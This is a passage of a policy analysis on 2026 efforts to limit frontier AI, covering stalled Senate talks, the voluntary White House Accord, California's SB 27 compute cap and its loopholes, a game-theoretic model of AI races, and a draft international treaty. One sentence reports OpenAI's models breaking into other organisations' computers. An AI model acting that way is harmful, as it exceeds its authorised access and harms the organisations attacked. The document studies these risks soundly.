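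Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised to match the commitment. He said that pacing would be worth its considerable costs, but also that progress would continue to be rapid. Musk also supported a slowdown, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated one.

Trump turned the idea down on 13 September. He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". In a post the next day, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. It is a fair question. AI leaders may be frightened, or they may expect the regulation to hurt their rivals more, but neither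 motive is a reason to think the danger unreal.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

For a few days in September 2026, Congress seemed ready to act. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. By 11 September the negotiators were disagreeing about how far the bill should go, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026).

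One proposal was a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary would have had the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking such steps. The strength of the proposal would depend on what the secretary could do if the proof was poor. It would resemble SB 1047 if the secretary could stop a release, and otherwise would be closer to SB 53, but with a better-informed official reading the developers' disclosures.

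Other members of Congress made three bipartisan proposals. The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a human could activate. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a broader bill, the Frontier Act. As Solender describes them, none of the three would have capped AI capabilities.

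Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so support from both parties was necessary, but it was far from enough. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, indicated that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach while Trump remained opposed. By 16 September, the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

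Cruz, who was negotiating with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, confirmed the standstill two weeks later. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) quotes him as saying he was "frustrated" that the two sides had no agreement. A committee vote would have to wait for the short session after the election.

Cruz also stopped a smaller measure, Virginia Democrat Mark Warner's bill to create an AI safety board. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. A single senator's objection can stop a bill from passing without a full debate, so that procedure suits uncontroversial bills, and AI safety had become controversial.

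Solender points out that crises are when Congress still passes large bipartisan laws, citing the 2022 gun safety law. President Joe Biden signed it about a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Passing an AI law in three weeks in September 2026 was therefore hard but not hopeless. The important difference may be that Biden had asked for a gun law, while Trump was calling the danger from AI a hoax. Members of Congress also faced an election, and few voters were going to choose a candidate based on AI.

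These weeks are a hard test of the hope that political will can appear suddenly. Attention came suddenly, but the election calendar, the 60-vote rule and the president's opposition did not change, and nobody had an agreed text ready.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, hours after Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signing came too late to have stopped the talks, but it probably made them harder to restart.

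The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for from companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including checks for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for unintended hacking
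- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of the above

The accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because it includes the outside audits that California's legislators removed from the bill. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But no law requires them to keep any of these commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Each company's auditors report to its own board, and a company that ignores them faces no fine. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

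According to the accord, it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

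A voluntary accord can help a later law by getting companies used to audits, so that legislators can ask them only to keep doing what they have promised. Opponents of a law can also cite the accord as a reason that none is needed. Which happens will depend partly on whether outsiders can check that the companies kept their promises.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which in the government's new vocabulary sounds like a ban on all AI. The confusion would be more of a problem in a campaign than in court, because a well-written bill defines its own terms.

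Five days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). As with the June framework, the administration kept decisions about AI in the executive branch.

### Whether companies should set the terms

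Some of the sharpest criticism of Amodei's plan came from another AI executive, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), he objected that a few powerful companies in one country would agree on the standards and on how fast the technology should advance. If AI is as consequential as these companies say, Gomez argued, a small group with the same commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

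Gomez has an interest too, since his company would have to follow rules that larger rivals wrote, but the objection doesn't depend on his motives. Companies that jointly decide how fast to improve their products are acting much like a cartel, even if their reason is good. A limit set that way would be easy to attack, and a public that has little trust in AI executives might not defend it.

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that independent auditors would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish what they are committing to. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have two protections that an evaluator invited by a company lacks. The bank can't send them away, and they work for an agency that can punish it.

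Critics gained more material in the week of the accord. Basu notes that, on the day the companies signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company in that position has strong reasons to want some rules but to keep them mild.

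The companies respond that they want government involvement. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere, and says some of the coordination is impossible without government support. Lehane asked for mandatory national requirements. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI could improve its safety work without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. The companies can reasonably argue that voluntary measures are better than nothing if the government won't act.

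This answer gives a good reason for a company to start before the law does, but not for companies to settle the standards among themselves. A company also risks little by supporting regulation in general while no bill is close to passing. How it responds to a particular clause is a better test of its support, and in California and New York companies had pressed for weaker clauses.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that a slowdown coordinated between companies and countries was "highly unrealistic". She suggested that governments could act without industry's agreement, either by making companies more liable for the harm their systems cause or by limiting their access to electricity, water and the other resources that data centres need.

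### Steps with China

Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons. Agreements to test models before release would be harder, followed by a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

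The two governments did not get far through these steps. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump refused at the start of October to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. In his post of 14 September, Trump had argued against American rules by claiming that Xi had just promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way. If each leader justifies his own lack of limits by pointing to the other's, neither will move first, even if both are sincere.

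The refusal also matters for domestic law, because the president cites the race with China as a reason not to slow down and would have to negotiate an end to that race.

### Money and the midterms

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees preparing for the 2026 elections with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over state ones. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Anthropic backed the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

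Brockman also signed the accord for OpenAI, so the company has called for national safety rules while its president funds a campaign against the politicians who write state ones. These positions are consistent if one thinks only national rules make sense, but so far only the states have such rules.

It is hard to tell how many votes this money changed. Leading the Future's advertising against Bores attacked his earlier work at the data company Palantir, not his AI law, which suggests that its strategists didn't expect voters to punish him for regulating AI. The main point of the spending may be its effect on legislators elsewhere, who can see what happens to a colleague who sponsors a strong bill and decide to sponsor a milder one.

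The Democrats won the midterms on 3 November. Any bill that Congress had not passed by early January 2027 would lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lieu had already suggested to Democratic leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if the party won back the House. Such a committee could question executives under oath and draft legislation, so that Congress would at least have a text ready for the next crisis.

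A federal law limiting AI would be hard to pass, because Trump remains president until January 2029 and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The most likely federal law is probably a bargain in which companies accept some national testing or reporting in return for relief from state laws. That could be a bad trade for people who want limits, because it might block bills like SB 27, California's pacing bill, before they pass. California will have a new governor in January 2027, so the governor who vetoed SB 1047 won't decide whether to sign its successors.

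### What separated success from failure

| Measure | Main demand | Who could stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Audits, and no release of unreasonably risky models | California's legislature and governor | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Published safety plans and incident reports | The same | Signed, without audits |
| RAISE Act (2025) | At first, no release of unreasonably risky models | New York's legislature and governor | Signed, without that ban |
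| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (2025) | No state enforcement | Both houses of Congress and the president | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Export controls (June 2026) | Withdrawal of two models | The administration | In force for 19 days |
| Senate safety bill (2026) | Perhaps a duty of care | A committee, 60 senators, the House and the president | Stalled before the election |
| White House Accord (2026) | Internal controls and outside audits | The signatories | Signed, not legally binding |

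The measures that passed tended to be weaker, cheaper for companies and subject to fewer people's approval. Because these differences occurred together, seven cases can't show which mattered most. Comparisons within a single state are more informative. In California and New York, the number of people who could block a bill hardly changed between the strong version and the weak one, but the power to keep a model off the market and the size of the fines did. Strength and cost therefore seem to have decided the outcome at the state level.

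Even mild proposals failed in Washington, which suggests that the number of people who had to agree was an obstacle. If five people must all approve a bill and each is 80% likely to do so, it has about a one-in-three chance of passing. With three people, the chance is about half. This calculation is only a rough guide because politicians influence one another. The president's opposition in September, for example, mattered far more than one refusal among five because it gave Republicans in Congress a reason to wait.

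Public alarm about AI peaked in 2026 just as the House was about to leave for six weeks, which hurt the chances of passing limits. Congress has no deadline for acting on an AI bill, whereas California's governor must sign or veto a bill by a known date. The sponsor of a failed bill in California can also return with a new one within months, as Wiener did.

Choosing a venue for AI limits involves a trade-off between speed and durability. The administration was the fastest both to act and to reverse itself. States acted within a year or two, and their laws were still standing in December 2026, though Congress could override them. A federal law would be the hardest to pass and probably the hardest to undo.

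SB 27's cap on research computing would burden a leading company much more than the audit requirement that companies got removed from SB 53. Judging by the record up to August 2026, such a bill would have had little chance. Since then, the heads of several leading companies have called for a slower pace. The bill leaves the cap's percentage blank, so none of them has yet had to respond to a specific figure. Their response when California's legislators propose one will be better evidence of their position than anything they signed in September.

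## Whether a capability cap would hold once written

A cap can stay in force and still restrain nobody if companies find ways around its wording or technical progress makes its numbers obsolete. SB 27, California's pacing bill, is a good test case because its supporters have published a list of its faults. An international cap would face the same problems, and each government would also have to trust its rivals' reports.

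### What SB 27 would require

Senator Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two campaign groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027, as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, and the bill's two limits are due to start on 1 April. That would be very fast, since California's laws normally take effect in the January after they pass unless two-thirds of each house votes to start them sooner.

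The bill still leaves blank the percentage for its research compute cap and the length of its deployment lag. The lag is the wait before a new model may be used to help with frontier research. During that time, a company also couldn't use the model's output to improve how it builds frontier AI.

From July 2027 California's emergency services office could limit the rate of progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of computing power for safety. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter and that the bill is aimed at five companies. Mowshowitz thinks the office's powers could extend to absolute limits on capability. Adjusting the caps regularly is a good way to keep them effective as the technology changes, but it also gives lobbyists a chance every quarter to get them loosened.

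Companies would have to publish monthly reports on what their models can do, how they divide their computing power, and how much their employees think AI is speeding up their work. Lifland and colleagues explain that a company that broke the rules could face a court order and a fine for each violation on each day. The maximum fine would be $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, and the percentage is also blank. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and there are no criminal penalties.

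Lifland and colleagues worry that these fines are too small. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, which is far more than the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53 and over a third of the smallest research budget the bill covers. But a company that expected to gain billions by reaching a new capability first might still pay it, so whether the fines deter violations depends largely on the missing percentage.

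### Ways around the research cap

To enforce the cap, somebody has to decide which work counts as frontier research. Training a larger model clearly does and answering customers' questions clearly doesn't, but much of a company's work is harder to classify. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety work and for serving customers. In doubtful cases they would count the work, because wrongly exempting research that speeds up AI does more harm than wrongly including research that doesn't. They also think small uses of computing power can be ignored. These rules are sensible, but a company would still have a reason to relabel its largest doubtful projects as safety research.

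SB 27 measures computing power in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose half of a company's chips are rated at two units of computing per hour and the other half at one, but both kinds are equally useful for research. If the company does all its research on the lower-rated chips, it reports a research share of one-third while using half of its useful capacity. Lifland and colleagues note that companies with a wider mix of chips have more room to understate their research share this way, so the rule would also be unfair.

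Better accounting could close much of this gap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), each company would log every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the person who ran it and the model involved. Dean and Larsen think that this basic log is too easy to cheat, but that further checks could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead. If that means 6 percentage points, a company with a cap of 20% could use 26%, which is 30% more research computing than the law allows. A cap could still work if the legislature allowed for this error when setting the percentage.

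Dean and Larsen's example company spends 66% of its computing power on capabilities research without pacing and 20% with it. With 3.3 times as many chips, the company could do as much of this research under pacing as it did before. If it doubled its chips every year, this would take about 21 months. The emergency services office would have to keep lowering the percentage to maintain the same effect.

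A large developer could also have start-ups do AI research with its newest model. They could use the model without any wait, and their work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues fear that the results would get back to the developer. Some developers might escape the cap altogether by moving enough of their research to smaller models, because the bill's $1 billion spending test counts only research on models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

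Nobody outside the companies would be able to check much of this at first. The bill requires independent verification of the monthly reports only from 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap starts, and until then the regulator has no power to audit. One member of Lifland's group gives a median date of May 2027 for an AI system better than the best human AI researchers, and the others give dates later that year. If these forecasts are roughly right, the companies would be assessing their own compliance during the months that matter most.

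Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate computing power, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee the companies' AI agents, and it gives Anthropic's own figures for each. Anthropic also let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

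A state inspector bound to secrecy could see such evidence without publishing it. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret it. An inspector can count chip-hours far more reliably than judge the speed of research. This is one reason to prefer SB 27's compute cap to a direct limit on the rate of progress.

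### How a fixed threshold erodes

Lifland and colleagues' main concern is that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That number would stay the same while researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less computing. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Over the 18 months between the start of the cap and the start of verification, the gain would be:

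6^1.5 ≈ 15

An exempt model trained in October 2028 could therefore be as capable as one trained with about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in April 2027. To hold capability constant, legislators would have to lower the threshold to about 7 × 10^23 operations over those 18 months.

The rate of progress is very uncertain, with estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

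| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over 18 months | Time for an exempt model to match an older one trained with ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 times | 15 months |
| 60 times | 465 times | 7 months |

The last column uses a factor of ten because some of the best models are already that close to the line. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan also says that public estimates of these figures have usually been too high.

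The exemption would weaken the deployment lag more slowly than Lifland and colleagues suggest, unless progress is much faster than sixfold a year. They think a newly trained exempt model could probably beat the larger, older models that a lag of several months would allow. At sixfold a year, three months of progress has the same effect as only 1.6 times as much computing, so a new exempt model would beat a three-month-old one only if the older model was barely above the exemption threshold. At sixtyfold a year, the figure is 2.8 times. Their concern is still a good reason to change the bill, because a law has to work for years.

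A threshold based on training compute also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, limiting the compute available for research makes more sense than relying on the size of a training run, because researchers need compute to discover the algorithms that make the threshold obsolete.

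OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring results instead, using pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so it falls as models improve. Companies would agree on a series of loss limits and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit wouldn't weaken as algorithms improved, because a better algorithm would lower the loss and bring the company to the limit sooner.

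Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that reached the limit could still build a much more capable model by putting all its effort into that second stage. A rule based on loss would also need tests of the finished model.

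Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. If the cap covered a large developer's models of any size, that developer could no longer use better algorithms to avoid it. The spending test would need the same change. The cap still wouldn't cover smaller companies, and some of them might eventually train dangerous models for well below $1 billion.

### A speed limit, and a company's own version

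Amodei published his second essay a week before the Californian bills. It outlines a law that would make frontier developers assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also slow capability growth in general and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement with a waiting period like SB 27's lag. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the waiting period to be 60 to 90 days.

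Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said the wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

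Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he is almost speechless at how inadequate the 14 days are. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car. He assumes, optimistically, that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law.

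Even those totals are too generous, because a company would keep doing research with its previous model while it waited. Largely for this reason, Lifland's group estimated that a lag of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic's wait would presumably achieve much less. The six-week delay to pretraining may hold the company back more, but it happens only once.

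Anthropic's version is also easier to escape, because the company decides which of its models advance the frontier and can end the experiment whenever it likes. Under SB 27, time would be counted from the developer's last change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the rule would apply to every model above 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues still find the bill's wording somewhat vague and think it might need to be more specific to be enforceable.

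The experiment could help a later law, because if Anthropic observes the wait and continues to do well, its rivals will find it harder to argue that any wait would ruin them. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently weren't alarmed, though one morning's trading proves little and they might react differently to a 90-day wait.

### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

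A Californian law can't bind developers in China. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that whether rival states race depends on how bad each thinks it would be to lose control of superintelligence, contrary to the common assumption that they always will. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

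In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means developing with maximum safety, so one side still reaches superintelligence eventually. A state that wins without a catastrophe gets a payoff of 1, and if the winner takes all, the loser gets 0. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, which reduces both states' payoffs by C. So C = 5 means that a catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good.

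Racing improves a state's chances. With the paper's low setting for technological uncertainty, a state that races against an equally capable rival that pauses wins 82% of the time. Its expected payoff is:

0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C)

When C is 5 this comes to 0.08. If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. The table gives the payoffs to one of two equal states, calculated from the paper's formulas.

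| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

At C = 1 both states race, although both would be better off pausing. At C = 5, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of trust, they want to pause together but each fears pausing alone. At C = 10 neither needs to trust the other.

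The results change when one state is ahead. The next table shows the smallest C at which pausing is better, for equal states and for a leader that would win 73% of the time if both sides did the same thing.

| State | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The leader | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| The leader's rival | 2.8 | 13.4 |

A lead of this size makes a mutual pause harder to start, because the state that is behind has more to gain from catching up. Both states must put C at 2.8 or more, compared with 1.6 when they are equal. But once C reaches 4.3, the leader will pause whatever its rival does, and the rival then prefers to pause too. For two equal states, that threshold is 8.9. If the lead is large enough to give the leader a 95% chance of winning, the leader always pauses, but its rival races unless C is at least 3.9.

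These thresholds look low to anyone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction, but they depend on several generous assumptions, including that a pause removes all the risk. If a pause only lowered the risk from 15% to 10%, and racing gave the same advantage in speed, the threshold for a stable mutual pause between equals would rise from 1.6 to 6. How well a moratorium holds therefore depends partly on whether alignment researchers use it to reduce the risk.

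Beliefs about risk matter even more. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on expert surveys, but a government acts on its own estimate. If it put the risk from racing at 1%, and racing still gave the same advantage, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to 38. A leader like Trump, who called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, would race at almost any C. Roussel and colleagues want future versions of the model to let the two states hold different beliefs.

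They also argue that governments are taking the risk more seriously, citing open letters, polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new national safety institutes. These show rising concern, but a government can set up an institute to test models while giving up almost nothing in the race. The United States and China have taken another small step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline could change beliefs about the risk if one side used it to report something frightening.

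In this model, at C = 5, a state that knows its rival has paused does best to pause too, even if it could cheat undetected. Inspections help by reassuring each side that the other has paused. At C = 2, a state facing an equal rival should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 79% likely to do so, but at C = 5 that threshold falls to 20%. Inspections can therefore be less reliable the more both governments fear losing control. If only one of them is afraid, inspections have to catch cheating, which is harder.

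The model treats each country as a single player making one decision, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election in two years may value a quick win more than the country's long-term safety. They also expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium less likely.

### Why restraint may get harder

Governments that came to fear AI enough to want to stop it might no longer be able to. Barnett, who works at MIRI, lists 15 ways this could happen and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse and six difficult.

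Whether a cap would hold depends most on whether a dangerous model has already been trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch every small group of chips that could run it. Deleting the model wouldn't remove that need, because nobody knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that no copy survives. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and companies routinely make many copies during training.

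Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more dangerous one. By that standard, the window may already be closing, since Amodei says that AI systems are now speeding up the development of their successors. A rule limited to training would have been enough in 2023, but by the end of 2026 a rule might also have to cover how companies use their existing models, as SB 27's deployment lag does.

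Other changes would make a cap harder to maintain, but not impossible. Chips are spreading through legal sales and smuggling, and better methods of splitting one training run across many sites (distributed training) could let developers avoid the large data centres that inspectors would watch. More efficient algorithms would reduce the number of chips a secret project needed.

Society could also come to depend on AI. When companies, armies and individuals rely on AI every day, people will notice the immediate losses from limiting it more than the danger the limits prevent. Investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and people may grow attached to AI companions. Barnett accepts that lost jobs or serious misuse could turn people against AI instead. The American polls fit both possibilities, since people used AI more in the year to March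 2026 but thought worse of it. Barnett would reduce the problem by letting people keep the models they already have, so that a limit would take away only future improvements.

Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. His proposals include keeping track of chips, building location checks into new ones, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. These measures would be fairly cheap and would not stop anyone from building AI.

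The argument is persuasive about algorithms and copied models, which governments can't take back. It is weaker about politics, because Barnett himself classes the influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections as reversible. A treaty could also become easier to enforce if tamper-resistant chip monitoring, which is still at the prototype stage, improves. Whether waiting helps or hurts therefore depends on whether inspection methods improve faster than algorithms, which they probably won't unless governments pay for work on inspection.

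### A draft agreement between states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, describes what a treaty might contain. They estimated that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. Their agreement therefore aims to include every country, with the United States and China in charge.

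The agreement sets these limits:

- Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations is illegal.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Further training of a model that already exists may use no more than 10^23 operations.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

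This is far stricter than California's SB 27. The ceiling is a tenth of the amount of computing at which that bill starts to apply, and below the about 4 × 10^24 operations used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. People could go on using existing models.

The limit on chips is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 operations, but only about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22. An inspector could miss a run that should have been monitored, but a secret project would need far more chips to break the ban quickly.

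Better algorithms would also lower these numbers. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the largest safe unmonitored group would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three years. Governments would then have to monitor individual computers, which might be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. They also warn that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

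For this reason the agreement also bans research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade inspection. Scher and colleagues call this ban controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make the limits last. They think it is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments could therefore interview them and protect whistleblowers. These measures would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

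The agreement also includes a process for updating its thresholds. The head of its technical body could change them at once in an emergency, but a change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each would have a veto. If they disagreed, the old threshold would return, even if better algorithms had made it useless. A safer rule would lower the threshold automatically each year unless both governments agreed not to, so that a deadlock would result in the stricter limit.

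Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Inspections could leak secrets, the United States would give up its lead, and a government could abuse its powers to monitor chips and researchers. They think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They also accept that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to increase trust.

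They would keep the restrictions for decades if necessary. One condition they suggest for lifting them is that alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they work on. If that research went badly, the limits would have to survive many changes of government in Washington and Beijing.

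## Earlier limits on technologies and what became of them

An agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted might have to last for decades. Some limits on other technologies have lasted that long, while others lapsed within a few years, and not always because they failed.

### Nuclear testing and the freeze campaign

Governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). In a first, informal attempt to stop, the United States and the Soviet Union both suspended testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later (Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty*). In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests (Arms Control Association, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

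The public wanted nuclear tests to end mainly because they spread radioactive dust, or fallout. Weapons designers and the armed forces would lose their way of testing new warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections, which the Soviet Union distrusted. In July 1963 they avoided this dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, and they finished negotiating in 12 days (JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). Each side would watch for violations with its own instruments.

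Fallout dropped, but testing continued underground. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

A 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. The United States had already stopped testing by then, and since 1993 it has used a programme called Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship to maintain confidence in its warheads without explosions (Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025)). The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents expected other countries to cheat undetected. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 particular countries ratify it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

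Even so, North Korea is the only country to have tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. A worldwide network of stations already monitors for tests, but inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect, so very small explosions are hard to rule out. The United States says China carried out one in June 2020, but the seismic data are inconclusive.

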